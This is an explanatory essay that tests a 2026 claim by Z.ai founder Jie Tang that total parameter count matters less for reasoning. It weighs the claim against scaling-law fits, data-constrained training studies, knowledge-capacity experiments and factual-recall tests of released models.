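# Does total parameter count stop mattering? The evidence on model size, depth and post-training

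## The claim and what it could mean

A large language model continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest published models now have trillions of them. Researchers and journalists have long used parameter count as shorthand for a model's capability, because larger models trained on more text did better on most tests. Whether that shorthand still works matters to anyone who pays for training, buys chips or forecasts what a model of a given size can do.

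On 19 August 2026 Jie Tang, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and the founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), published an essay titled "Thoughts About Scaling Law" on the social network X. In the opening lines, which Wolf (2026) reposted, Tang wrote that every model release now ends with someone asking how many parameters the model has, and that this "isn't a question that can be answered on its own". He said the answer also depends on how much data the developer has, where the developer plans to spend compute, and who will run the model under what conditions. Tang argued that once a model has room for the knowledge it needs, further reasoning ability comes from something other than its total size.

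Five days before the essay appeared, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, a model of about 750 billion parameters built on the same foundation as its predecessor. A month before that release, the rival model Kimi K3 had caused a stir with 2.8 trillion parameters (Lü, 2026, *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*). Outsiders asked why Z.ai had not trained something new, and Zhang's *智谱创始人唐杰聊Scaling Law*, a Chinese summary of the essay, presents it as Tang's reply to them. Z.ai is also a listed company, worth roughly $80 billion at the time according to Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model*. Tang was defending a product as well as a theory, which is a good reason to check the theory against experiments that other people ran, though it is not an argument against it.

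### Parameters, passes and training stages

A model receives text as tokens, each a word or a fragment of one, and represents every token as a list of numbers. Each list passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward step transforms each token's list separately. According to an explainer from the University of New Mexico, about half of a typical mid-sized model's parameters are in the feed-forward steps and about 38% are in attention. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass and produces a prediction for the next token, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes. A model that writes out intermediate text before its answer (a chain of thought) gets more computation because every extra token adds another pass.

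Researchers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* gives two approximations that are enough for most of what follows. A model with ℓ layers, each working on lists of m numbers, has N ≈ 12m²ℓ parameters. Training it on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND FLOPs. The forward pass uses about a third of that, or two operations per parameter per token, and calculating how to adjust the parameters uses the rest.

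Both formulas describe a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Adding layers to a dense model simultaneously increases its room for storing facts, the arithmetic per token, and the number of successive steps in a forward pass. If the bigger model reasons better, we cannot tell from that comparison alone which of the three increases was responsible.

A mixture-of-experts model (MoE) loosens this tie. In most of its layers, many smaller sub-networks, called experts, replace the single feed-forward step, and a router sends each token to a few of them. GLM-5.3 has 78 layers and 256 experts, and the router picks 8 for each token, according to the cloud provider Vultr. The model stores about 750 billion parameters in total, of which about 40 billion are active, meaning they are used to process a given token. The active share is about 5%, higher than the 3%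 of experts used, because every token also uses the attention steps and other shared parts. Published totals for this family of models vary slightly. SemiAnalysis lists both 744 billion, Z.ai's headline figure, and 753,329,940,480, the count of numbers in the files.

Z.ai pretrained GLM-5, the first model of this family, on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to its model card, *GLM-5*. The model has 40 billion active parameters, so the 6ND rule puts its pretraining compute at about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. A dense model of the same total size would have needed almost nineteen times as much compute to train on the same text.

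Depth, the number of layers a token passes through, can also vary independently of total size. Inc. Russia reported that GLM-5.4, which Z.ai announced in November 2026, passes each token through the same 28 layers twice. The second pass adds depth and computation but no parameters. Some layers may contribute little to the output, so researchers also speak of effective depth, the number of layers that contribute substantially. They measure it in several competing ways.

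Training has three stages. In pretraining, the first and longest, the model learns to predict the next token in very large amounts of text. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on selected material such as mathematics, code and long documents. *A Survey on LLM Mid-training* (2025) treats it as a stage with its own data choices and scaling laws. These two stages produce the base model. Post-training is everything afterwards, including fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

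### What Tang argued

Tang's case starts from the separation that MoE models allow between total and active parameters. In Zhang's account of it, total parameters determine how much knowledge a model can store, including rarely needed facts, while active parameters and the effective depth of each forward pass determine how long a chain of reasoning it can carry out. On this account, adding total parameters helps more with questions whose answers are already written down somewhere than with questions the model has to work out.

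His example is the search for software flaws, a task on which GLM-5.3 had improved sharply. In one common type of flaw, a program takes a length from a network message and checks that it is not too large. The check treats the length as a number that may be negative, so a negative value passes. Several calls later, another function treats the same value as a huge positive number and copies that much data into a space too small to hold it. A model that has stored thousands of old flaw reports may recognize the pattern, but to find this instance in code that nobody has examined, it has to follow the value through every function between the check and the copy. *Death of Params*, Latent Space's English summary of the essay, gives the length of such chains as twenty or more steps.

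Small error rates compound over long chains of steps. OhmyNews' *카파시의 질문 "검색하는 AI는 아무것도 쌓지 않는다* calculates that AI agents in general would get only 36% of twenty-step tasks right at 95% accuracy per step, but 82% at 99%. A modest gain in reliability per step can therefore look like a new ability at the level of the whole task. But the calculation doesn't show where reliability comes from. A step can fail because the model has lost track of the value it was following, which would fit Tang's account, or because it lacks a fact about the programming language, which more storage might have supplied.

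Tang accounts for missing facts with a threshold. In Latent Space's paraphrase, the ability to sustain a long chain of reasoning does not depend on total parameter count once a model has reached "a certain knowledge-holding threshold". Zhang gives a similar condition. Neither reports a number for the threshold, and one would be hard to supply because there is no obvious point at which a model knows enough. Models learn common facts early, but there are almost always more rare facts to learn, and a model looking for flaws in an obscure file format may need them. This is the weakest part of the argument, because even if storage and reasoning depend on different quantities, it does not follow that one of those quantities stops contributing.

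Tang offered two pieces of evidence. One is a set of 2025 experiments by Roberts and colleagues that compare memorization and reasoning in MoE models of different shapes. The other is GLM-5.3, which he called a controlled experiment. It has the same base model, architecture, and total and active parameter counts as GLM-5.2, but had about another month of reinforcement learning on long tasks. It scored 60 on an index of tests compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, while GLM-5.2 scored 53. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training.

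The design is sensible for an experiment on post-training, but it has an obvious gap as evidence about size, because Z.ai held size constant. Better results after more post-training show that the post-training helped. They don't show that adding parameters would have been useless.

### How far he qualified it

Zhang reports that Tang chose post-training because it had the most room for improvement at the time. Tang added that this did not mean the other factors had reached their limits. The size of the base model, the pretraining data and the compute in each forward pass were all still under consideration, and the next step might also involve changes to mid-training and pretraining.

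Z.ai's record fits the qualified version much better than the slogan, since a developer that thought extra parameters had stopped helping would have little reason to add them. In February 2026 it went from 355 billion total parameters in GLM-4.5 to 744 billion in GLM-5, while active parameters rose only from 32 to 40 billion. It wrote in the GLM-5 model card that scaling was "still one of the most important ways" to make models more intelligent. After GLM-5.4, according to Inc. Russia, the company said that its next model would be much larger and would increase parameters and depth together.

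Tang had drawn the distinction between knowledge and reasoning months before the August release. In a January open letter, which Chen (2026) published in *智谱上市首日，唐杰发内部信*, he wrote that the company's 10-billion-parameter model of 2020 fell far short for two separate reasons: it held too little knowledge, and it could not reason as people do. Lai, Liu and colleagues' *A Survey of Post-Training Scaling in Large Language Models*, which Tang co-authored, presents post-training as a way around the shortage of good internet text and the rising cost of pretraining. Both problems make models harder to scale up, but neither implies that a larger model would be no better.

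Z.ai restated the idea in November, when it introduced GLM-5.4. OhmyNews quotes the company as saying that memory tasks benefit from more parameters and reasoning tasks from more effective computation. This version of the claim has no threshold.

### Four readings

"Size stops mattering" can mean several things, and loose use of the word "scaling" adds to the confusion. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out that the industry has applied the word in turn to parameters, compute, data, reinforcement learning and the length of reasoning chains, although clear scaling laws exist only for how pretraining error falls with model size and data. Tang's claim is about reasoning ability, for which no comparable law exists.

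Saturation is different from diminishing returns. If successive doublings of size add 8, 4, 2 and 1 points to a test score, returns are diminishing but size still matters. Saturation means that a further doubling adds nothing measurable. The two are easy to confuse when tests are small. For example, GLM-5.3 scores 28.5% on a 105-task benchmark listed on its model card, and chance in the selection of tasks alone gives that score a standard error of about four points. A test of that size could not reliably detect a real gain of two points from a larger model.

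The strongest reading is that past some size, adding total parameters improves no ability. One pair of properly trained models above that size would refute this if they differed only in total parameters and the larger was reliably better at even one task, such as trivia. Tang cannot hold this view, since he says that total parameters determine how much a model knows, but headlines such as "Death of Params" encourage it. If the size isn't specified, the claim is also hard to refute, because a defender can answer each counterexample by raising the threshold.

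Tang's remarks about MoE models come closest to a knowledge-only reading, in which extra total parameters keep adding knowledge but past some point stop improving reasoning. To test this, a researcher would add experts while keeping active parameters, depth, training data and post-training the same, then measure the models' recall of facts and their reasoning on problems that need many steps. The reasoning problems would include every necessary fact in the prompt, so that better recall couldn't raise the scores. If the reading is right, recall scores should keep rising as experts are added, while reasoning scores should level off. If reasoning scores keep rising too, the reading is wrong. Dense models can't be used for this test because all their parameters are active, so the total can't be increased separately.

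On a budget reading, knowledge and reasoning both keep improving with size, with no threshold, but the next unit of compute improves the model more when the developer spends it on something else. Tang's explanation of GLM-5.3 commits him to this reading. The claim applies to a particular moment, because post-training also has diminishing returns, and after enough of it a larger base model could again become the better use of compute. The claim would be refuted if two teams started from the same model with the same budget, one spent it on a larger base model and the other on more post-training of the existing one, and the larger model performed better. As Tang insists, the budget should also include the cost of running the model, which can change the result. A model that will answer billions of requests justifies more spending on training to keep it small than one that will answer a few thousand.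 GLM-5.3 does not test the claim, because Z.ai did not build the larger model for comparison.

Finally, the claim could mean that there are local ceilings, where size stops limiting performance on a particular task under a particular training recipe. The ceiling would differ between tasks and move when the recipe changes. Arithmetic puzzles need few facts, so performance on them might level off at a small model size, while performance on diagnosing rare diseases might not level off at any size built so far. Two outcomes would count against local ceilings. Scores on every task might keep rising with size until they reach the test's maximum, in which case the flattening would only reflect the test's limit. Or scores on all tasks might level off at about the same size whatever the recipe, which would suggest a more general ceiling.

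Comparisons between released models will rarely settle this last question. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert judged the model exceptional at coding for its size and probably narrower than the leading American models. A 750-billion-parameter model would match much larger rivals at coding and trail them on other work if coding had a local ceiling, but also if the company had simply concentrated its post-training on code.

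## What scaling laws say about a size threshold

Scaling-law experiments isolate the effect of size better than comparisons between released models do. A research team trains dozens or hundreds of models with the same recipe, varying their size and the amount of training text, and fits a formula that predicts the loss, which is the average error on text the models have not seen. The error on a single token, measured in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. At a loss of 1.8 nats, a model typically gives the correct token a probability of about one in six.

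### A formula with no end point

The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 dense models at the AI company DeepMind:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. Fitting the formula to the runs gave the other five numbers, published as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, however well the model is trained. B/D^b is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

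Each doubling of N shrinks the N term by about 21%. At a billion parameters a doubling lowers the loss by 0.074, and at a trillion by 0.007. The gain keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the formula describes diminishing returns and has no threshold. The N term does not depend on D, so doubling a model's size lowers the loss by the same amount whether it was trained on one trillion tokens or thirty. But if the D term is much larger than the N term, extra compute lowers the loss more when it is used to train on more text, and size can seem to have stopped mattering.

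Returns to compute diminish steeply. Lu (2026) derives in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* how loss falls with compute when a developer divides it optimally between model size and training text. With the published coefficients, halving the part of the loss above E, the irreducible loss, takes about 90 times as much compute.

But the lack of a threshold is partly an assumption. Hoffmann and colleagues chose a formula in which loss keeps falling as models grow, and fitted it to models of up to about 16 billion parameters. A formula in which loss stopped falling at 500 billion would have fitted the same runs equally well. They also noticed slight curvature in their results, which suggested that the best model for a very large compute budget might be smaller than the formula predicts.

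The N term also combines different kinds of size. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* replaces it with separate power laws for the width and number of layers. In a fit to about 200 of the same runs, each term shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to its variable (the exponents are 0.98 and 1.2), and neither stops shrinking at any size.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Two years earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had favoured larger models much more strongly. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters at OpenAI and found that the best model size grew as the 0.73 power of compute, and the best amount of text as the 0.27 power. A developer with ten times the compute would therefore make the model more than five times larger but train it on less than twice as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion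 parameters and DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment is during training and is normally lowered towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning rate schedule for every run and estimated the results of shorter training from measurements taken partway through, before the rate had fallen. This made shorter training look worse than it was, which contributed to their conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

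To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion), on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, and by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The formula accounts for this result without any ceiling on model size, although the result is sometimes taken as evidence against size. Moving from Gopher to Chinchilla raises the N term by 0.03 because the model is smaller, but lowers the D term by 0.09 because it was trained on more text, so the extra text more than offsets the smaller size.

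Kaplan and colleagues came closest to proposing a threshold. Two of their fitted laws contradicted each other at very large scales, because the compute law predicted a lower loss than the data law allowed for the small amount of text in their allocation. The two curves crossed at about a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. They conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance there, and warned that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The conjecture assumed that training text would grow slowly with compute, and Hoffmann and colleagues overturned that part of the allocation.

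### Doubling size or data at a trillion parameters

For a dense model with a trillion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens, about as much text as Z.ai used for GLM-5, the published Chinchilla coefficients predict a loss of 1.79. The N term contributes 0.034 of that and the D term 0.069, so even an infinitely large model would lower the loss by only 0.034. Doubling the parameters would lower it by 0.007, and doubling the text would lower it by 0.012. Under the 6ND rule, both doublings require the same training compute, so adding text looks like the better use of it.

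The published coefficients have a fault, however. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original runs from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. The original team confirmed that its fitting procedure had stopped too early. The published fit also implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter. The new fit gives about 20, which matches the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. With the refitted coefficients, doubling the parameters of the trillion-parameter model now lowers its loss more than doubling the text does (0.007 against 0.005).

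*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives another set of coefficients, for C4, a public collection of web text. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), Sardana, Portes and colleagues fitted the formula to 47 of their own models, the largest with 6 billion parameters. The table applies each set of coefficients to the same trillion-parameter model. The fits use different text, so values can be compared only within a row.

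| Fit | a | b | Doubling N lowers loss by | Doubling D lowers loss by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.007 | 0.012 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Sardana and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.027 | 0.012 |

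The closest thing to a threshold is the model size above which doubling the training text helps more than doubling the parameters. For 30 trillion tokens, that size is about 200 billion parameters using the printed coefficients and about 2 trillion using the refit. This size increases with the amount of text. A developer who passed it would have a reason to add text first, but would still gain from a larger model.

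We can't be very confident in the third decimal place of any of these predictions. The example has about 60 times the parameters and 60 times the tokens of the largest models in the Chinchilla experiments. It needs about 60,000 times the largest compute budget at which Hoffmann and colleagues compared models of different sizes. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to the Chinchilla runs that used less compute and used it to predict the losses of those that used more. The predictions were already poor when the gap in compute was only 50 times, and they got worse as the gap widened.

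The coefficients also depend heavily on which runs go into the fit. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), the exponent for size ranges from about 0.16 to 0.71 across different texts and selections of runs. *Skaling* (2026) changes the formula to link N and D, so that the value of extra size depends on how much text the model was trained on. On one collection of runs, this cut the error in predicting larger models by about two thirds, but it barely improved predictions for the most distant runs.

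These results are also hard to apply to the models Tang was writing about, because all the fits in the table come from dense models, where the total and active parameter counts are the same. GLM-5 trained on about 38 tokens per total parameter but more than 700 per active parameter, and the formula doesn't specify which count to use as N.

### The cost of serving a model

Many developers train models far smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends, on far more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is the optimum only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget, which excludes the cost of running the model afterwards. Choosing a smaller model therefore does not necessarily mean that developers consider extra parameters useless.

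Sardana and colleagues included the compute used to answer users. Answering takes only forward passes, so the lifetime total is 6N × (training tokens) + 2N × (tokens served). They looked for the model that would reach a given loss with the least lifetime compute. If a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens in use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28% of the lifetime compute. The smaller model's N term is about 0.034 higher, and the additional text lowers the D term by the same amount. If the developer expects little use, the saving disappears and the optimum returns to the Chinchilla rule.

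The smaller model is therefore cheaper at equal quality. The calculation assumes throughout that a larger model trained on the same text would be better. Otherwise, the smaller model would not need extra training to match it.

The formula does imply a minimum size for this trade, because a small model's loss can never fall below E + A/N^a, however much text it is trained on. With the printed coefficients, a model less than about a tenth the size of a Chinchilla-style model could never match its loss. With the refit, the limit is about a seventh. To see whether small models level off in practice, Sardana and colleagues trained one with 150 million parameters on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and larger ones on up to 1,000. The loss was still falling at the end of the longest runs, but it fell more slowly than a formula fitted to shorter runs predicts. Calculations based on the published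 coefficients therefore probably favour small models somewhat too strongly.

### When the text runs out

So far, every extra token has been new. But *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year while the compute used for pretraining quadruples. If the text is fixed, a developer can use more compute only by repeating the text, enlarging the model or training several models.

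Kim and colleagues trained models of 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters on the same 200 million tokens of web text, going over the text several times. With standard settings they appeared to find a size threshold, because the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million one even after they tuned the number of passes for each size. The larger models were probably overfitting, or learning peculiarities of the training text that do not carry over to new text.

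The problem was too little weight decay, which discourages overfitting by pulling parameters slightly towards zero at each training step. The larger models needed over thirty times the usual amount. Once Kim and colleagues had tuned it, the loss fell at every increase in size. They fitted the results with 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, where N is the number of parameters in billions. This is a clear case of the local ceiling described earlier, since the limit moved when the training settings changed. Someone who had run only the first set of experiments could reasonably have concluded that size stops helping at 600 million parameters.

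The fit has a floor of 3.43, which depends on the amount of text. By this fit, an infinitely large model would beat the 1.4-billion-parameter one by only about 0.035. That estimate is rough because it comes from fitting three numbers to four model sizes, and repeating the runs with different random seeds moved the floor by up to 0.02.

Averaging the predictions of several models, a method called ensembling, can get below that floor. Kim and colleagues independently trained several 300-million-parameter models and found that an ensemble of three, with 900 million parameters in total, had a lower loss than the projected limit for a single model of any size. In the 2026 conference version, they measured an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, which performed as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. Their more prominent figure of 5.17 times is a projection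 that assumes infinitely many infinitely large models.

They also trained a single 300-million-parameter model on text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. A model an eighth of the ensemble's size therefore kept much of the benefit of the extra parameters. A developer might need many parameters during training but fewer in the model it serves.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) turned these findings into a general formula. The formula keeps the three Chinchilla terms, subtracts a gain for ensembling and adds a penalty for repetition, P(R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ, where U is the number of different tokens in the text and R is the number of passes over it. The penalty is zero on a single pass but grows with N on repeated passes, so past some size a larger model does worse.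 An earlier recipe with the same penalty reached its lowest loss on 100 million tokens, 3.35 nats, at a budget of 10^19 FLOPs, and more compute then raised the loss.

Baron and colleagues increased weight decay along with model size and the number of passes over the text, and allowed ensembles. With ten times the compute, their loss fell below 3.20 and was still improving. For a fixed text, the size they recommend for each model rises at first and then levels off, because other uses of compute become more effective. Nearly all further compute goes into training more models for the ensemble, so the total number of parameters keeps growing.

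Q Labs, the authors' company, drew a much bolder conclusion in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026), where one heading is "Parameters are all you need". The paper applies the formula to 5 trillion tokens and 10^29 FLOPs and gets around 1.7 quadrillion parameters across all the models in the ensemble, about 7,000 times as many as the Chinchilla rule would give.

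Nobody has trained a model close to a quadrillion parameters. Baron and colleagues fitted the formula to models of 30 million to 398 million parameters, excluding some lookup tables, and tested it on models of up to 1.17 billion. They used between 25 million and 400 million different tokens and at most 10^20 FLOPs. The projection goes beyond those tests by a factor of a billion in compute and more than a million in parameters. Recommendations about repetition can change over much smaller increases in scale. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) mixed a 100-million-token text with a larger general one and found that the best number of repetitions for a small model may not be the best for a larger one. The measured results are good evidence that larger models can get more out of the same text at small scale, but weak evidence about models with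 a quadrillion parameters.

### Lower loss and better reasoning

All these formulas predict loss. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers still had to find out whether lower loss led to better performance on the tasks people care about.

Loss is an average over all tokens, and few tokens depend on a difficult inference. Suppose one token in a thousand does, and a better model nearly triples the probability it assigns to the correct token in each of those cases. The average loss would fall by only 0.001, a seventh of the predicted gain from doubling a trillion-parameter model, although the better model might solve many more problems. A larger model could also achieve the entire gain of 0.007 by predicting names, quotations and obscure facts more accurately, without reasoning any better. Loss could therefore keep falling forever as models grow, even if the knowledge-only reading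 of Tang's claim is correct.

Loss is a fairly good guide to average performance across many tasks. Sardana and colleagues found that it closely tracked their models' average score on a large collection of tests. The relationship was less consistent for individual categories such as symbolic problem solving, partly because the smaller models often did little better than chance.

A model that predicts text better than another can still score lower on a test. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in all 19 of the collections on which Hoffmann and colleagues compared them, including one of mathematics problems. Yet on MMLU it scored 32% in college mathematics, where Gopher scored 37%, and 33% in formal logic, where Gopher scored 36%. Guessing would give 25%, so both models were weak at these subjects and the differences may be chance.

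## How much knowledge parameters hold, and whether there is ever enough

A model's loss on ordinary text depends on grammar and inference as well as facts, so researchers cannot tell from it how much of the model's size is used for memory. They can measure memory more directly by training a model on invented facts, because they then know exactly how much there was to learn.

### Counting stored bits

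Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, each with a name, gender, birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. A program chose nearly all of these at random, so a model could not work out someone's university from the rest of the biography and had to store it. The program also varied the wording, using 50 sentence templates for each attribute. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained models similar to GPT-2 from scratch on only these biographies.

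They measured what the models had learned in bits. Picking one university out of 300 takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. A model that gives all 300 the same probability has stored 0 bits. One that gives the right university a probability of one half has stored 7.2 bits, 1 short of the full amount. In general, a model that gives probability p to the right one of K equally likely values has stored log₂ K + log₂ p bits. A person's attributes total 47.6 bits, plus a few for the name. Adding up the bits for everyone and dividing by the number of parameters gives the model's capacity ratio. Only the words that state facts count, so skill at predicting stock phrases doesn't affect the result.

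When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of depth or width. Even models without feed-forward steps came close. With 100 appearances per fact, storage fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested quantization, which stores the trained parameters with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory to run. Storing each parameter in 8 bits lost no knowledge, but using 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter.

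The result for MoE models is the most relevant to Tang's claim. Models with 32 experts used only 8.8% of their parameters for each token, yet their capacity was lower than that of dense models of the same total size by a factor of 1.3. Parameters that are idle for most tokens can therefore still hold facts, as Tang's account requires.

### What 750 billion parameters could hold

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 750 billion parameters could store 1.5 trillion bits, or about 190 gigabytes, which is enough for 31 billion of the imaginary biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the facts in English Wikipedia and English textbooks total less than 14 billion bits, so on their figures the model could hold about a hundred times as much.

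A real model of this size would store less than that. Most facts on the web appear far fewer than 1,000 times, and some parameters have to handle grammar, code and problem-solving. Junk text also takes up capacity. In one experiment, seven of every eight training tokens were junk. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the junk reduced the useful knowledge stored by a factor of 20. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, the reduction was only 1.3-fold. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text shrank the 20-fold loss to 2-fold, so the same number of parameters stored ten times as much useful knowledge.

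The 2-bit figure also depends on the experiment. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports about 3.6 bits per parameter for models trained on random sequences. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses a similar method with random labels and finds about 0.8 bits. The table applies each ratio to 750 billion parameters.

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Capacity at 750 billion parameters |
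|---|---|---|
| Random sequences (*How much do language models memorize?*) | 3.6 | 338 GB |
| Biographies, 1,000 appearances (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 188 GB |
| The same, in an MoE model | 1.5 | 144 GB |
| Biographies, 100 appearances | 1 | 94 GB |
| Random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.8 | 74 GB |
| Biographies, parameters cut to 4 bits | 0.7 | 66 GB |

So 190 gigabytes is an upper bound only for facts learned under the conditions of the biography experiments. It is also a long extrapolation, since the largest models in those experiments were roughly a thousand times smaller.

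All three groups found that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute this. They trained one-layer models on up to 49,920 random facts, showed them each fact as many as 40,000 times, and looked for the narrowest model that could recall every one. The necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so a slightly wider model could recall many more facts.

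But their parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each name in the data and grew with the number of facts. Random facts can't be compressed, and each parameter has a fixed number of bits, so the number of facts stored could not keep growing exponentially with the parameter count if that count included every parameter. Their argument that earlier researchers stopped training too soon is more persuasive, although few real facts appear 40,000 times in training.

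### The long tail of facts

When the list of facts is fixed, there is a threshold beyond which more parameters add no knowledge, as Allen-Zhu and Li point out. Ten million of the imaginary biographies, for example, contain about 520 million bits, so a model with roughly 260 million parameters could hold them all.

The web is a much longer list of facts, and some are mentioned far more often than others. Suppose there are a trillion facts, and the second most common is mentioned half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Suppose also that models store the most common facts first. A model that stores the top billion then covers 76% of all mentions. Storing ten billion raises this to 84%, and a hundred billion to 92%. Each tenfold increase in the number of stored facts adds another eight percentage points until the list runs out.

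Whether a billion facts is enough for a model depends on which facts its task requires. The model can answer about three quarters of questions if people ask about each fact in proportion to how often the text mentions it, but only one in a thousand if an examiner picks questions evenly from the whole list.

To learn a rare fact, a model needs to see it often enough in training as well as have room to store it. More parameters can't supply a fact that the training text almost never mentions. For example, a famous bridge may appear in thousands of documents, but few of those give the year it opened. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found this pattern across many released models. For the best-known places and institutions in its test, models got 73% of questions about names right but only 47% of questions about founding years. For obscure ones, the gap was just four percentage points.

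### Testing recall in released models

This Li is Bojie Li of the AI company Pine AI, not the Li who worked on the biography experiments. He wrote a test of 1,400 questions whose answers a model must remember because it can't work them out. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly easy ones, since a model can't write questions about facts it doesn't have. Another 557 came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 asked for a computer scientist's field and a piece of evidence, such as a paper or a co-author. The remaining 97 were written by hand or carried over from earlier versions of the test.

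Li used six reference models, ranging from a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to sort the questions into seven tiers of 200. A question went into the third tier, for example, if the third model answered it and the second did not. The first tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, the fifth one about when Eliot, Maine, was founded, and the seventh one about where a minor river in northern Russia ends. None of the reference models could answer the questions in the seventh tier.

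In the first version of the paper, Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 89 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, against the logarithm of their total parameter count. The line accounted for about 92% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.917). In a revised version with 93 models, each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to the score.

The overall line averages over large differences between the tiers. Most models get over 98% of the questions in the first two tiers right, so extra size can hardly help there. In the fourth tier, a tenfold increase in size adds about 30 points, with no sign of levelling off within the range of open models. In the seventh tier, the typical score is about 8%. This pattern is partly built in, because Li sorted the questions by which models could answer them. But it still illustrates that a model can have enough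 knowledge for one set of questions and far too little for another.

For MoE models, total parameters predicted recall better than active parameters (R² = 0.79 against 0.51 in the first version, and 0.67 against 0.41 in the revision). Two researchers, signing as Benjamin and Lawrence, reran the analysis and found that these figures exaggerate the difference, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters and such a narrow range makes a high R² hard to achieve. When they used recall to estimate size instead, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones. They still concluded that an MoE model with 600 billion total parameters recalls facts like a dense model of the same size. This agrees with the biography experiments. Later comparisons of memorization with reasoning in MoE models test the other half of Tang's distinction.

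Li also found that open models released in 2026 recalled these facts no better than models of the same size from 2023. Over roughly the same period, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about two points a month at a given size. Better training methods evidently improved reasoning much more than memory for rare facts, which fits Tang's distinction.

Size may still matter for reasoning. Across the 30 models for which Li had GPQA scores, size accounted for about half of the variation in scores. But larger released models also tend to differ from smaller ones in their training data and post-training, so none of these correlations isolates the effect of size.

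### Estimating the size of closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the parameter counts of their leading models. Li estimated them by using his line to find the size at which an open model would get the same score. In the first version of the paper, he estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 5.3 trillion.

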